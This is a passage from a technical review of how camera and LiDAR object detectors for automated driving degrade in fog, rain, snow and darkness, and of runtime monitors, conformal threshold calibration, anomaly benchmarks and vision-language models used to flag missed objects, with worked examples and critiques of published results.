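In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC, an ETH Zurich dataset with 490 images in fog, 1,661 in rain, 496 in snow and 487 at night. The table gives each detector's mAP on clear days, the percentage lost in each condition, and its expected calibration error (ECE).

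| Detector | mAP, clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | ECE, clear | ECE, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.602 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.670 | 0% | 25% | 23% | 53% | 0.020 | 0.014 |
| YOLO11m | 0.682 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% | 0.021 | 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.559 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% | 0.202 | 0.256 |
| DETR | 0.280 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% | 0.438 | 0.579 |

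Expected calibration error measures how well confidence scores match reality. The researchers sort all N detections into bins by confidence and compare, in each bin B, the average confidence with the share of detections that are correct:

ECE = Σ (|B| ÷ N) × |share correct in B − average confidence in B|

Suppose a detector reports 100 boxes on a clear day. Of 60 boxes with a confidence of 0.9, 54 are correct, and of 40 with a confidence of 0.5, 18 are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. At night, the detector reports half as many boxes in each group, and the same share of each group is correct. The ECE is still 0.02, but the detector has found 36 objects instead of 72. The ECE leaves out the 36 missed objects because it is calculated only from reported boxes.

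The YOLO detectors show this pattern. At night, YOLO11m lost more than half of its mAP, and the share of people it found fell from 55% to 36%, yet its ECE improved slightly. Mahin and colleagues conclude that the YOLO detectors' confidence stays reliable in bad weather. That is true for the boxes the detectors report, but it doesn't protect against missed objects. With Faster R-CNN and DETR, the scores themselves also became less reliable.

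Fog can still impair detection, despite the 0% loss. The clear and foggy images come from different datasets, and the clear ones contain about 11 cars each, compared with 4 in the foggy ones, which may make the foggy scenes easier in other respects. The mAP also gives each of four classes equal weight, and the fog images contain only 23 buses, which the detectors happened to find easily. For people alone, every detector lost between 9% and 13% in fog. The night averages have a similar weakness, because they include just 22 trucks, of which each YOLO detector found five. But the night images contain many people and cars, and the detectors still lost 35% to 49% for people and 22% to 34% for cars.

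### Conformal risk control

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, leave the detector as it is and lower its confidence threshold in bad weather. To decide how far, they use conformal risk control, a statistical method that turns a tolerated rate of misses into a threshold. It works as follows:

1. Choose the tolerated miss rate α, for example 20%.
2. Run the detector on *n* labelled images and keep even very weak boxes. Taylor and colleagues keep everything with a score of at least 0.001.
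3. For each possible threshold τ, compute the share of objects missed in each image, and average these shares over the images. Call the result R(τ).
4. Correct for the limited number of images by adding an imaginary one in which the detector misses everything.
5. Use the highest threshold at which the corrected average is still within α:

(n × R(τ) + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

Suppose a developer has 99 labelled images taken in fog and tolerates 20%.

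| Threshold | Average share missed | Corrected average | Within 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.260 | 0.267 | no |
| 0.40 | 0.220 | 0.228 | no |
| 0.30 | 0.195 | 0.203 | no |
| 0.25 | 0.170 | 0.178 | yes |

Of these four thresholds, the developer would use 0.25. The threshold of 0.30 stayed under 20% on the labelled images, but the margin was too small to rule out luck.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that, with this method, the expected share of missed objects in a new image is at most α if two conditions hold. First, lowering the threshold must never increase the misses, which is true here because a lower threshold only adds boxes. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) shows that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. Second, the new image and the labelled ones must be exchangeable, which means, roughly, that the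 new image could just as well have been one of the labelled ones. An image taken in thick fog does not meet this condition if the labelled images show light mist.

Even when both conditions hold, the guarantee applies to an average over many images and many possible calibration sets, not to any particular drive. It also counts all objects equally, so a pedestrian missed in an image with twenty objects adds only 5% to that image's score.

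A developer could set a monitor's alarm threshold with the same rule by counting the labelled error frames on which the monitor raises no alarm. FCOS produced 98 error frames on KITTI. If the developer tolerates a missed-error rate of 5%, the monitor could miss up to three of them, because (3 + 1) ÷ 99 is about 4%. With only ten error frames from rainy nights, the lowest rate the method could guarantee is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%, even if the monitor caught all ten.

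### One threshold, or one for each kind of weather

Taylor and colleagues tested the method on YOLOv8x, a detector trained on everyday photographs. Their baseline was the first step of SeqCRC, a method from *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) that calibrates the confidence threshold before it adjusts boxes and classes. For bad weather, they used DAWN, a set of real traffic photographs, of which 889 had usable labels: 256 in fog, 187 in rain, 203 in snow and 243 in blowing sand. They randomly split the images into calibration and test halves 200 times.

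With a budget of 20%, a single threshold for all of DAWN missed 25.1% of the objects in fog and broke the budget in 98% of the splits. The method had controlled only the average over all the weather in the pool, and better results elsewhere made up for the fog. When the researchers calibrated a separate threshold for each kind of weather, the share missed was between 18.8% and 19.4% in all four. The price was 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. (A false alarm here is a box with no real object in it, which is different from a monitor's false alarm about a whole frame.)

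Limiting missed objects at night led to many more false alarms. On BDD100K, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of the objects at night. Separate thresholds for the night conditions brought the miss rate back within 20%, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. At ten images a second, 117 per image would send more than a thousand false objects a second to the tracker and planner.

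The separate thresholds were almost mathematically certain to meet the budget, because the researchers drew both halves of every split from the same collection, which made them exchangeable. *ReCIRC* (2026) notes that, for a loss between 0 and 1, the expected loss is normally also at least α − 2 ÷ (n + 1). With about 128 fog images for calibration, that puts the expected miss rate between 18.4% and 20%. The experiment therefore gives useful figures for the trade-offs of a miss budget, but it does not test whether a threshold calibrated in one fog works in the next. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) gives more weight to labelled images that resemble the current one. Its guarantee then contains an error term that depends on how much the new conditions differ from the old, which a car in unfamiliar fog cannot measure.

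Between 11% and 18% of the objects had no matching box, even among boxes scoring as low as 0.001, so no threshold could have met a miss budget of 10%. To notice those objects, a car needs another sensor or a monitor that does not depend on the detector's boxes.

### The trade-off dial

A fixed miss budget leaves the number of false alarms open. Taylor and colleagues propose to fix the exchange rate instead. The user chooses λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one missed object, and the car minimises

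cost = λ × missed objects + false alarms

Suppose a box has a probability *p* of containing a real object. Keeping it costs 1 − *p* false alarms on average, and dropping it costs λ × *p*. Keeping the box is cheaper when

p ≥ 1 ÷ (1 + λ)

If the half-hidden pedestrian in the shopping street has a box with *p* = 0.12, then at λ = 10 the expected loss is 0.88 for keeping the box and 1.2 for dropping it, so the car keeps it. At λ = 3, the expected loss for dropping it is only 0.36, so the car drops the box and misses the pedestrian.

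The rule works only if *p* is accurate. In the simple version, each λ corresponds to one confidence threshold. The full version uses a set of decision trees to estimate *p* for every box from 68 features, such as the box's size, its overlap with stronger boxes and the detector's scores for other classes. Taylor and colleagues fitted the trees on 21,831 BDD100K images.

The evidence for the dial is still thin. On other BDD100K images, the estimated probabilities had an ECE of only 0.11 percentage points. However, the detector produces about 150 candidate boxes per image, most of them false, and a model can reach a low ECE by giving nearly all of them a probability close to zero. In DAWN's fog images, the estimates were clearly too low near 9.1%, the cut-off for λ = 10, where 17% of the boxes were real. A user willing to accept ten false alarms per avoided miss would in effect get only about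 five, so the car would be less cautious in fog than intended.

Adding features from inside the detector lowered the cost by 2.8% on BDD100K and by 0.5% on DAWN, compared with trees that used only the context of each box. The researchers have yet to publish the main comparison, between the full dial and a single threshold. They found that separate thresholds for each kind of weather brought no real gain at a fixed λ, with costs between 0.98 and 1.03 times those of one threshold. This is consistent with the earlier result because the two methods have different aims. At night, when finding each extra object brings many false alarms, the dial allows more misses.

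Taylor and colleagues plan to guarantee a limit on missed errors by using conformal risk control to set a minimum λ for each condition. This would probably bring back many of the false alarms at night. The car would once again have to detect which condition it is in, which using λ alone does not require.

The user chooses λ, and a single value may not suit all weather. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, calculate that a vehicle travelling at 48 km/h with a reaction time of one second needs 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt. If the detector first finds a pedestrian at 40 metres, the vehicle can stop in time on dry asphalt but not on wet. In their simulated drives towards a stop sign, fog and a low sun reduced the performance of five detectors the most.

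### How the car knows which weather it is in

Separate thresholds for each kind of weather are useful only if the car can tell fog from rain. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate the weather from the camera image and could not isolate fog. Weather service reports are too coarse, because they can miss a local fog bank or a road still wet after rain.

Maghsoumi, Atia and Fallah (2026), in *Weather-Aware Domain Adaptation for Street-View Weather Recognition*, trained four networks to distinguish clear weather, rain, snow, fog and sand. Their accuracy, averaged over the five classes, was 94% to 95% on images like those used in training, most of which did not show streets, but only 58% to 74% on street images. Adapting the networks with unlabelled street images raised their accuracy on street images to between 79% and 85%. These last figures are probably too high, since the researchers used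 accuracy on the labelled street images to decide when to stop training.

The adapted networks recognised 96% to 100% of the fog images, but only 67% to 76% of the rain images and 50% to 64% of the clear ones. A car that mistakes a clear day for fog would lower its threshold unnecessarily and produce more false alarms, while one that mistakes rain for a clear day would miss more objects. The networks also have no class for night, the hardest condition in the tests by Taylor and colleagues. Speed is less of an obstacle, because RECNet, from *Real-Time Environment Condition Classification for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), identifies weather and road conditions from single images 20 times a second.

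Developers could partly avoid the problem by calibrating on the network's answers instead of the true weather. They would collect all labelled images that the network calls fog, including those it misclassified, and compute one threshold for that group. The guarantee would then hold for every image the network calls fog, as long as the network makes the same kinds of mistakes on the road as on the labelled images.

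### Measuring the image instead of naming the weather

Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026), in *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems*, do without weather classes. They compute twelve simple statistics of each image, including brightness, contrast, sharpness and the share of overexposed pixels. A small network that has learned how common each combination of values is in BDD100K then gives the image a score L, which is low for unusual combinations. The detector's confidence threshold follows from

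threshold = ½ × tanh(0.15 × (L − 33)) + ½, but at most 0.7

An image with L = 33 gets a threshold of 0.5, and one with L = 23 gets 0.05. Adding artificial darkness, noise, dirt, blur, lens flare or a rolling-shutter fault to five photographs lowered the score. With YOLOv11, the variable threshold raised the average share of pedestrians found per image from 42.8% to 47.4% but lowered precision from 99.6% to 98.4%.

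The threshold of 0.7 that Kees and colleagues used for comparison is very strict; the usual default for YOLO detectors is 0.25. The precision of 99.6% also suggests that the detector could have reported many more pedestrians in any weather with few extra false detections. And because 33 is roughly the median score of the training images, the formula lowers the threshold for about half of ordinary images too. The comparison therefore does not rule out that a lower fixed threshold would have worked as well. Taylor and colleagues tried to choose a threshold for each image from its pixels, but their method failed the test they had set in advance.

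Dirt on the lens needs separate treatment. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) notes that mud or water drops usually stay in the same place from one image to the next, unlike falling rain, and that the car can clean them off. *SoilingNet* (2019) recommends locating the dirt, because detection may still work in the clean parts of the image. Published accuracy figures should be read with some caution, because *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) found that training data had leaked into the test data in WoodScape, a dataset for this task.

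### A poor image is not the same as a wrong detection

Aher's monitor estimates the severity *s* of twelve kinds of degradation from a single image, among them fog, glare, low light and a blocked lens. It combines them into a health score:

H = (1 − s₁)^w₁ × (1 − s₂)^w₂ × … × (1 − s₁₂)^w₁₂

The weights *w* reflect how dangerous Aher considers each problem. A blocked lens has a weight of 1.84, so a severity of 0.3 lowers the score to 0.52, which counts as critical. Compression artefacts have a weight of 0.76, so the same severity lowers the score only to 0.76. Aher trained the monitor on KITTI images with artificial degradations. It identified fog, rain and snow in real photographs from DAWN with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 84.2%.

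To test whether the warnings come in time, Aher increased each degradation in steps, ran YOLOv8n on the same images, and counted the detector as failing once its mAP had dropped by 20%. The monitor warned of all twelve degradations, but the detector failed under only seven. The five that did not make it fail were defocus, glare, dark image corners, sensor noise and wrong exposure. In the other seven cases, the warning came before the failure by an average of 0.47 on a severity scale from 0 to 1. The lead in seconds depends on how quickly the degradation worsens, since fog may thicken over several minutes but a splash of mud blocks the lens at once.

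The difference is clearest with a blocked lens. The health score fell sharply, but its correlation with the detector's mAP was only 0.25, because dirt has little effect on detection unless it covers a road user. A patch of mud over the sky triggers an unnecessary warning, while a small patch over a pedestrian may hardly change the score. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) also notes that two degradations that look alike to a person can affect a detector differently.

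Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested a monitor that compares the features a large general-purpose vision network computes for an image with those of clear-weather training images. With a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images, the best version failed to flag 2% to 8% of the real images taken in fog, in snow or at night, but 35% of those taken in rain. It flagged every image with artificial raindrops on the lens.

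They then used the monitor to filter images of Indian roads for a network that assigns a class to every pixel and was trained on European streets. The network's IoU, averaged over the classes, was 43.6% on all the images and 49.4% on the quarter that the monitor rated most familiar. Rejecting three quarters of the images raised the score by only 5.8 percentage points, so the network must have handled many of the rejected images about as well as the ones the monitor kept.

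## Comparing the detector with a general vision model in unfamiliar scenes

A corner case is a rare situation that training data hardly cover, such as a truck lying on its side across the lane. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, simulates encounters with an elephant, a lion, a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex and a broken-down truck that faces the wrong way and blocks the road (Waymo, 2026). Such events are almost impossible to record in large numbers.

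*Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) orders corner cases by how hard they are to detect. The easiest are a few wrong pixels, followed by a change of place or weather, then an unknown object such as the elephant. Unusual scenes made of known objects are harder still. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) gives the example of a known object in an unusual location. The hardest are events that only a sequence of images reveals. A 2019 definition by Bolte and colleagues, quoted in *A-Eye* (2022), also requires the object to be relevant and in a relevant location, so an elephant behind a zoo fence would not count.

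A monitor trained on recorded failures learns from few or no corner cases, so several recent monitors use a general vision model, a network trained on far more varied pictures than a driving dataset contains. An older approach uses only the detector's own training data.

### Storing the patterns seen in training

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built a monitor for image classifiers. Many networks use neurons that output either zero or a positive number. A layer's response to an image can therefore be written as a string of ones and zeros, with 1 for each positive output and 0 for each zero. After training the network, the researchers ran the training images through it again and stored, for each class, the strings that correctly classified images produced.

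In use, the monitor compares a new image's string with each one stored for the predicted class by their Hamming distance, which is the number of positions where two strings differ. For example, 10110 and 10011 have a distance of 2. If the distance to every stored string exceeds a set limit, the monitor raises a warning.

Cheng and colleagues tested this on German traffic signs, but only for the stop sign and with 21 of the 84 neurons in one layer.

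| Allowed distance | Images with a warning | Warnings on misclassified images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.9% | 10.1% |
| 1 | 15.0% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 41.2% |
| 3 | 4.6% | 54.5% |

With 21 neurons and an allowed distance of 3, each stored string also covers 1,561 similar ones. At this setting, the monitor gave no warning on 95.4% of the images, and 54.5% of its warnings were for misclassified images.

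These percentages probably come from very few images. All eight unrounded percentages are consistent with a test of 240 images. In a test of that size, the monitor would have raised 11 warnings at distance 3, six of them justified, so the true share of justified warnings could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 79%. The monitor would also have caught eight errors at distance 0 and missed at least two of them at distance 3.

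The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the figures don't show how the monitor handles unfamiliar signs. A traffic-sign classifier receives a picture that already shows a sign, so it can't fail to detect one. The survey by Schotschneider and colleagues describes later monitors that store ranges of activation values instead of ones and zeros. One from 2024 uses these ranges to look for out-of-distribution inputs to Faster R-CNN on KITTI and BDD100K.

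### An angle between two networks

Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction, which Zimmermann and colleagues published in March 2026, predicts whether the detector YOLOv8 has missed a person. It compares YOLOv8's activations with those of DINO, a general vision model that learned from images without human labels. Both networks stay unchanged, and only the parts that connect them are trained:

1. YOLOv8 processes the image, and the monitor copies its features for small, medium and large objects.
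2. DINO condenses the same image into 768 numbers.
3. Attention blocks merge YOLOv8's three sets of features and mix in information from DINO.
4. Two small networks convert the merged features and DINO's numbers into two lists of 64 numbers each, *a* and *b*.
5. The monitor computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

s = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖*a*‖ is the length of *a*. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, using lists of two numbers instead of 64, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (5, 0) give 15 ÷ 25 = 0.6.

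The training labels come from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. An image is unsafe if YOLOv8 misses at least one labelled person, and safe otherwise. A person counts as found only if the detection's IoU and confidence are both at least 0.5. Training treats (1 − s) ÷ 2 as the probability that the image is unsafe, so it narrows the angle for safe images and widens it for unsafe ones.

The researchers then set a threshold that rejects 5% of the safe images in a validation set. This threshold was s = 0.843, an angle of about 32 degrees. In the example above, the monitor would accept the first pair and reject the second.

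Two random lists of 64 numbers, treated as vectors, are nearly always close to perpendicular, so random features would usually trigger an alarm. Zimmermann and colleagues see this as a reason to expect alarms on unfamiliar images. But a network's features for an unfamiliar image are not random, so only testing can show whether the angle widens.

The angle itself seems to contribute little. Replacing it with an ordinary small classifier that takes both networks' features as input lowered person recall among accepted images from 84.5% to 83.7% and made no difference on unfamiliar kinds of image.

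### What the monitor rejects

On COCO's 2,693 test images, person recall rose from 64.3% without a monitor to 84.5% among the accepted images. Three standard out-of-distribution scores, which read only YOLOv8's features, reached about 65%:

- The nearest-neighbour score (KNN) is the distance from an image's features to those of the fifth most similar training image.
- GRAM checks whether the correlations between channels stay within the range seen in training.
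- ViM measures how much of an image's features lies outside the 100 main directions of variation in the training data.

The unfamiliarity scores had an AUROC of 0.525 to 0.543 for telling safe from unsafe images, compared with 0.929 for the new monitor. COCO's test images resemble its training images, so these scores had little unfamiliarity to measure, and unfamiliarity differs from error anyway. The scores were also learned from safe images only, while the new monitor learned from labelled failures. A fairer comparison is with small networks trained on the same labels using only DINO's features, which reached 69.1%.

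The published comparisons do not include a monitor trained on the same labels with only YOLOv8's features, so it is unknown how much DINO adds to the detector's own features. Replacing DINO with any of three other general vision models changed the result by less than one percentage point.

Zimmermann and colleagues don't report what share of images the monitor rejected. The 5% covers only safe images. If *q* is the share of unsafe images and *r* the share of them that the monitor catches, then

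share rejected = 0.05 × (1 − q) + r × q

Suppose half of the images are unsafe and the monitor catches two thirds of them. It would then reject 36% of all images.

The published figures give a minimum for the number of people in the rejected images. The test images show 10,777 people, and YOLOv8 found about 6,930 of them. It found 84.5% of the people in the accepted images, so even if all 6,930 were in those images, they would show only about 8,200 people. The rejected images must show the other 2,600 or so, or 24% of the total. The real figure is higher, because YOLOv8 will also have found some of the people in the rejected images.

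Rejecting images does not help YOLOv8 find anyone, and recall can rise simply because the monitor rejects crowded images. Consider 100 invented images:

| | Images | People | People found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 80 | 160 | 144 | 90% |
| Crowded | 20 | 240 | 120 | 50% |
| All | 100 | 400 | 264 | 66% |

A monitor that rejected every image with more than ten people would raise recall from 66% to 90%. Its false-alarm rate would be close to zero, because a detector that finds only half of the people will almost always miss someone in an image that crowded. But the monitor would use no information about the detector, and the accepted images would contain fewer correctly detected people than before.

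Zimmermann and colleagues use random rejection of images as a baseline, noting that it would leave recall unchanged. Rejecting images based on the number of people YOLOv8 detects would be a stronger baseline. DINO's features alone gave a weak result, which is some evidence that crowding isn't the full explanation, since those features probably indicate whether a picture shows a crowd.

The starting point of 64.3% also depends on the confidence threshold of 0.5. With a lower threshold, YOLOv8 would have found more of these people without any monitor.

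### Beyond ordinary photographs

To test whether the monitor generalises, the researchers applied it with the same threshold to six other types of image from COCO-O, a collection made for such tests. The table gives person recall among the images the monitor accepted.

| Image type | No monitor | Nearest neighbour | ViM | New monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon | 13.2% | 14.3% | 14.9% | 19.3% |
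| Sketch | 24.9% | 32.7% | 34.1% | 29.5% |
| Painting | 29.7% | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.2% |
| Handmade objects | 31.5% | 38.5% | 34.5% | 37.0% |
| Tattoo | 9.5% | 10.1% | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Weather | 66.1% | 68.3% | 67.3% | 71.4% |
| Average | 29.1% | 32.8% | 32.4% | 34.2% |

The new monitor has the best average, but its lead over the nearest-neighbour score is only 1.4 percentage points, compared with 19.4 on COCO. The nearest-neighbour score does better than the monitor on sketches and handmade objects, and ViM does best on sketches.

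These figures contradict two of the paper's claims. Its conclusion gives a person recall of 85% for both ordinary and novel images, but the measured average for the novel images is 34.2%. Its abstract describes a wide angle as a reliable sign of unsafe images when either network processes something new, but YOLOv8 missed 88% of the people in the tattoo images that the monitor accepted as safe.

The threshold is probably part of the problem, because the monitor still ranked images fairly well. Its average AUROC on the six types was 0.803, well above the nearest-neighbour score's 0.689. A stricter threshold might have rejected more of the unsafe images, but choosing it would require labelled images of each new type.

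These results don't come from driving tests. COCO shows people in kitchens and on sports fields as well as in streets, and some of the other images show people depicted in tattoos, which a car will rarely need to detect. The weather images are closest to what a car encounters. The monitor reduced the share of people missed by a larger percentage on these than on the other five types, but by a much smaller percentage than on COCO. The monitor also has to run DINO alongside the detector, and its delay has not been measured. The researchers suggest checking only every few frames to save time.

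### Marking unfamiliar objects on the road

Existing tests with rare objects on real roads usually measure something else. In SegmentMeIfYouCan, a widely used benchmark, a method must mark the pixels that belong to unfamiliar objects. An earlier version, RoadAnomaly, has 60 images. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as a test for objects outside the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a dataset of European street scenes.

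*SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) computes features for each part of an image with DINOv3, a successor to DINO. Separate networks have learned how common each combination of features is in Cityscapes, and a rare combination gets a high anomaly score. Another general model, SAM3, divides the image into objects, and the method averages the scores within each object. The method then assigns the lowest score in the image to anything SAM3 recognises as road, pavement, terrain, vegetation or sky.

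The table shows results for the version trained on Cityscapes, with average precision computed over pixels instead of boxes. The last column gives the share of normal pixels that the method wrongly marks as unfamiliar when it finds 95% of the unfamiliar ones. ISSU is a newer and larger benchmark.

| Test | Average precision | Normal pixels marked |
|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, small obstacles on the road | 95.5% | 0.04% |
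| SegmentMeIfYouCan, objects anywhere in the scene | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| ISSU, road obstacles, single images | 93.8% | 1.7% |
| ISSU, road anomalies, single images | 32.1% | 16.9% |

There is little room left for improvement on SegmentMeIfYouCan, but the anomalies in ISSU remain hard to detect. Even a small error rate can cover a large area, since 4.1% of an image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels is about 86,000 pixels. The method needs 7.7 seconds to process an image of that size on a powerful graphics card, and a car at 50 km/h travels 107 metres in that time.

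The benchmark's definition of "unfamiliar" leaves out many dangerous cases. Trucks and people are among the 19 classes, so neither an overturned truck nor the half-hidden pedestrian in the shopping street counts as unfamiliar. Waymo's list of simulated events also includes a car-sized tumbleweed, which the method would remove from the warnings if SAM3 recognised it as vegetation. The benchmark also doesn't check whether a car's detector had found the objects.

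### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in words, so it might notice that a familiar object is in the wrong place. Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, give the example of a truck carrying traffic lights, which a car could mistake for signals it must obey. They tested 32 models on CODA, a set of real road images with corner cases, by asking whether each scene was anomalous. They also tried a longer procedure in which the model describes the street, signs, road users and weather before giving its verdict. Finally, they trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, to answer directly.

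| Model and method | Accuracy | Recall | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, direct question | 85% | 70% | 24.9 |
| GPT-5, direct question | 83% | 77% | 28.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, five queries | 88% | 90% | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, before training | 55% | 48% | 1.74 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, after training | 94% | 91% | 0.08 |

The small trained model is fast enough for a car, at least on the hardware used. Its accuracy is harder to interpret because its training and test labels came from the same process, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash drafted the labels and two people reviewed and corrected them. The small model could therefore learn what these labellers meant by "anomalous", while the larger models had to infer it from the question. Larger models newer than these 2025 ones may also do better.

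About half of the test images showed an anomaly, a far higher share than a car would encounter. At that share, the trained model's precision of 97% implies a false-alarm rate of about 3%. If only one frame in a thousand showed an anomaly, the same rate would make about 97% of the alarms false. An anomalous scene also doesn't prove a perception error, because the detector may have found the truck and everything around it.

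Results on video are weaker. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) tested Cosmos-Reason1-7B, a model made for robots, on practice clips for the British driving theory test, giving it five frames at a time. It responded in 0.485 seconds and detected 77.3% of the hazards, but only 37.8% of its alarms were justified. Its overall accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 73% for answering "normal" every time.

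The researchers aimed for at least 90% recall and 80% precision. They report that the system meets the precision target, but the 82.8% precision they cite comes from a separate test on still images of road damage, in which recall was only 47%. No version they tested on video came close to 80% precision. A version compressed to save memory had the highest accuracy on video, 68.7%, because it rarely raised an alarm, but it missed 89% of the hazards.

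A model may also give a default answer without using the image. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) tested six open models on yes-or-no questions about driving in bad weather, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. Accuracy ranged from 60% to 78%. SmolVLM was right on 86% of the questions whose answer was no, but on only 44% of those whose answer was yes. The models also gave confident driving decisions when the researchers replaced the picture with a blank one.

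A model's activations can hold more useful information than its answer. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) drew a car's planned path onto simulated camera images and asked two models whether the path was safe. The models' answers flagged only 4.6% and 39.1% of the paths that led to a collision. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the activations just before the answer and calibrated its alarm threshold with a conformal method that gives more weight to similar scenes. This raised the share of dangerous paths flagged to 89.6% and 88.4%, close to the goal of 90%, on scenarios absent from the calibration data.

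The calibrated monitors also raised alarms on 51.8% and 44.5% of the safe paths. About 16% of all the test paths led to a collision, compared with 25% of the paths that triggered an alarm with the first model.

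## Checking one sensor or moment against another

A car that was 20 metres ahead a tenth of a second ago should still be there, and a car in the left image of a stereo camera should usually appear in the right image too. If a detector reports the car in only one of the two, it has probably missed it in the other. A monitor can check for such inconsistencies without human labels or access to the detector's activations.

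### Tracks and stereo pairs

*Failing to Learn* (Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) is an early description of the method. It used two sources of proposals to search large amounts of unlabelled driving video for cars that a camera detector had missed.

The first is a tracker that recognises each car by its appearance, so it can often keep following a car that the detector misses. The monitor matches the tracked boxes to the detector's current boxes, requiring an IoU of at least 0.5. It flags every unmatched tracked box as a possible missed car.

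The second source is a stereo pair. A point in the scene appears at slightly different horizontal positions in the two images, and the difference is its disparity:

disparity = focal length × distance between the cameras ÷ distance to the point

The monitor runs the detector on the images from both the left and right cameras. An object appears at a slightly different position in each image, and this shift is called disparity. With a focal length of 700 pixels and cameras half a metre apart, a car 20 metres away shifts by 17.5 pixels. The monitor moves each box from the right image by the median disparity of the pixels inside it, then looks for a matching box in the left image. It flags any box without a match as a possible detection error.

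Many proposals are wrong. Trackers drift or track the same car twice, disparity estimates are poor for small objects, and a car visible to one camera may be hidden from the other. A false detection in one image also produces a false proposal in the other. Ramanagopal and colleagues therefore trained a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, to separate the correct proposals from the wrong ones. It uses simple features such as a proposal's position, size and confidence, and how much other boxes overlap it.

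The three detectors and the filter were trained only on images from a video game, then tested on other game sequences and on KITTI's videos. The table gives the average precision of the proposals before and after filtering. The figure before filtering is roughly the share of proposals that were real misses.

| Detector and source | KITTI, before | KITTI, after | Game, before | Game, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
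| SSD, tracks | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| SSD, stereo | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Faster R-CNN, tracks | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Faster R-CNN, stereo | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| RRC, tracks | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| RRC, stereo | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

RRC was the most accurate detector, and its inconsistencies were the most reliable signs of a miss even without the filter. This suggests that the method will remain useful as detectors improve.

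But these scores cover only the cars that the monitor proposed. Adding the proposals to the detections raised the F1 score on KITTI from 69.6% to 73.9% for SSD, from 80.2% to 81.0% for Faster R-CNN and from 84.0% to 87.5% for RRC. If nearly all of RRC's boxes were correct, it would have found about 72% of the cars without the proposals and 78% with them, so the monitor would have recovered roughly a fifth of the cars that RRC had missed. Both sources contributed, since tracks gave 1,335 predicted errors for RRC and stereo gave 1,509, with only 493 in common.

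The main limitation, which Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method produces no proposal for a car the detector never finds. The pedestrian stepping out from behind the van in the shopping street has no track yet, and if the detector misses the pedestrian in both stereo images, the two results agree, so neither check flags the miss. Ramanagopal and colleagues give a similar example of a car pulling out of a driveway, where a detection ten frames later may come after the collision.

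A tracker drops an object after too many missed detections. In a worked safety case in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. A monitor based on this tracker could raise an alarm during the first nine frames but not during the last five.

Later monitors do not need an earlier detection. The network by Yang and colleagues predicts missed cars from a single image, and TRIM checks activations over several scans for signs of errors. Another approach uses the raw sensor data.

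### Looking for obstacles in the raw LiDAR points

A LiDAR detector can miss a cyclist even though dozens of laser pulses have bounced off the bicycle. *Safe Perception* (Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor that looks for these missed reflections with a geometric rule. The rule tests whether the car can drive over or under an object, so the monitor doesn't have to identify it.

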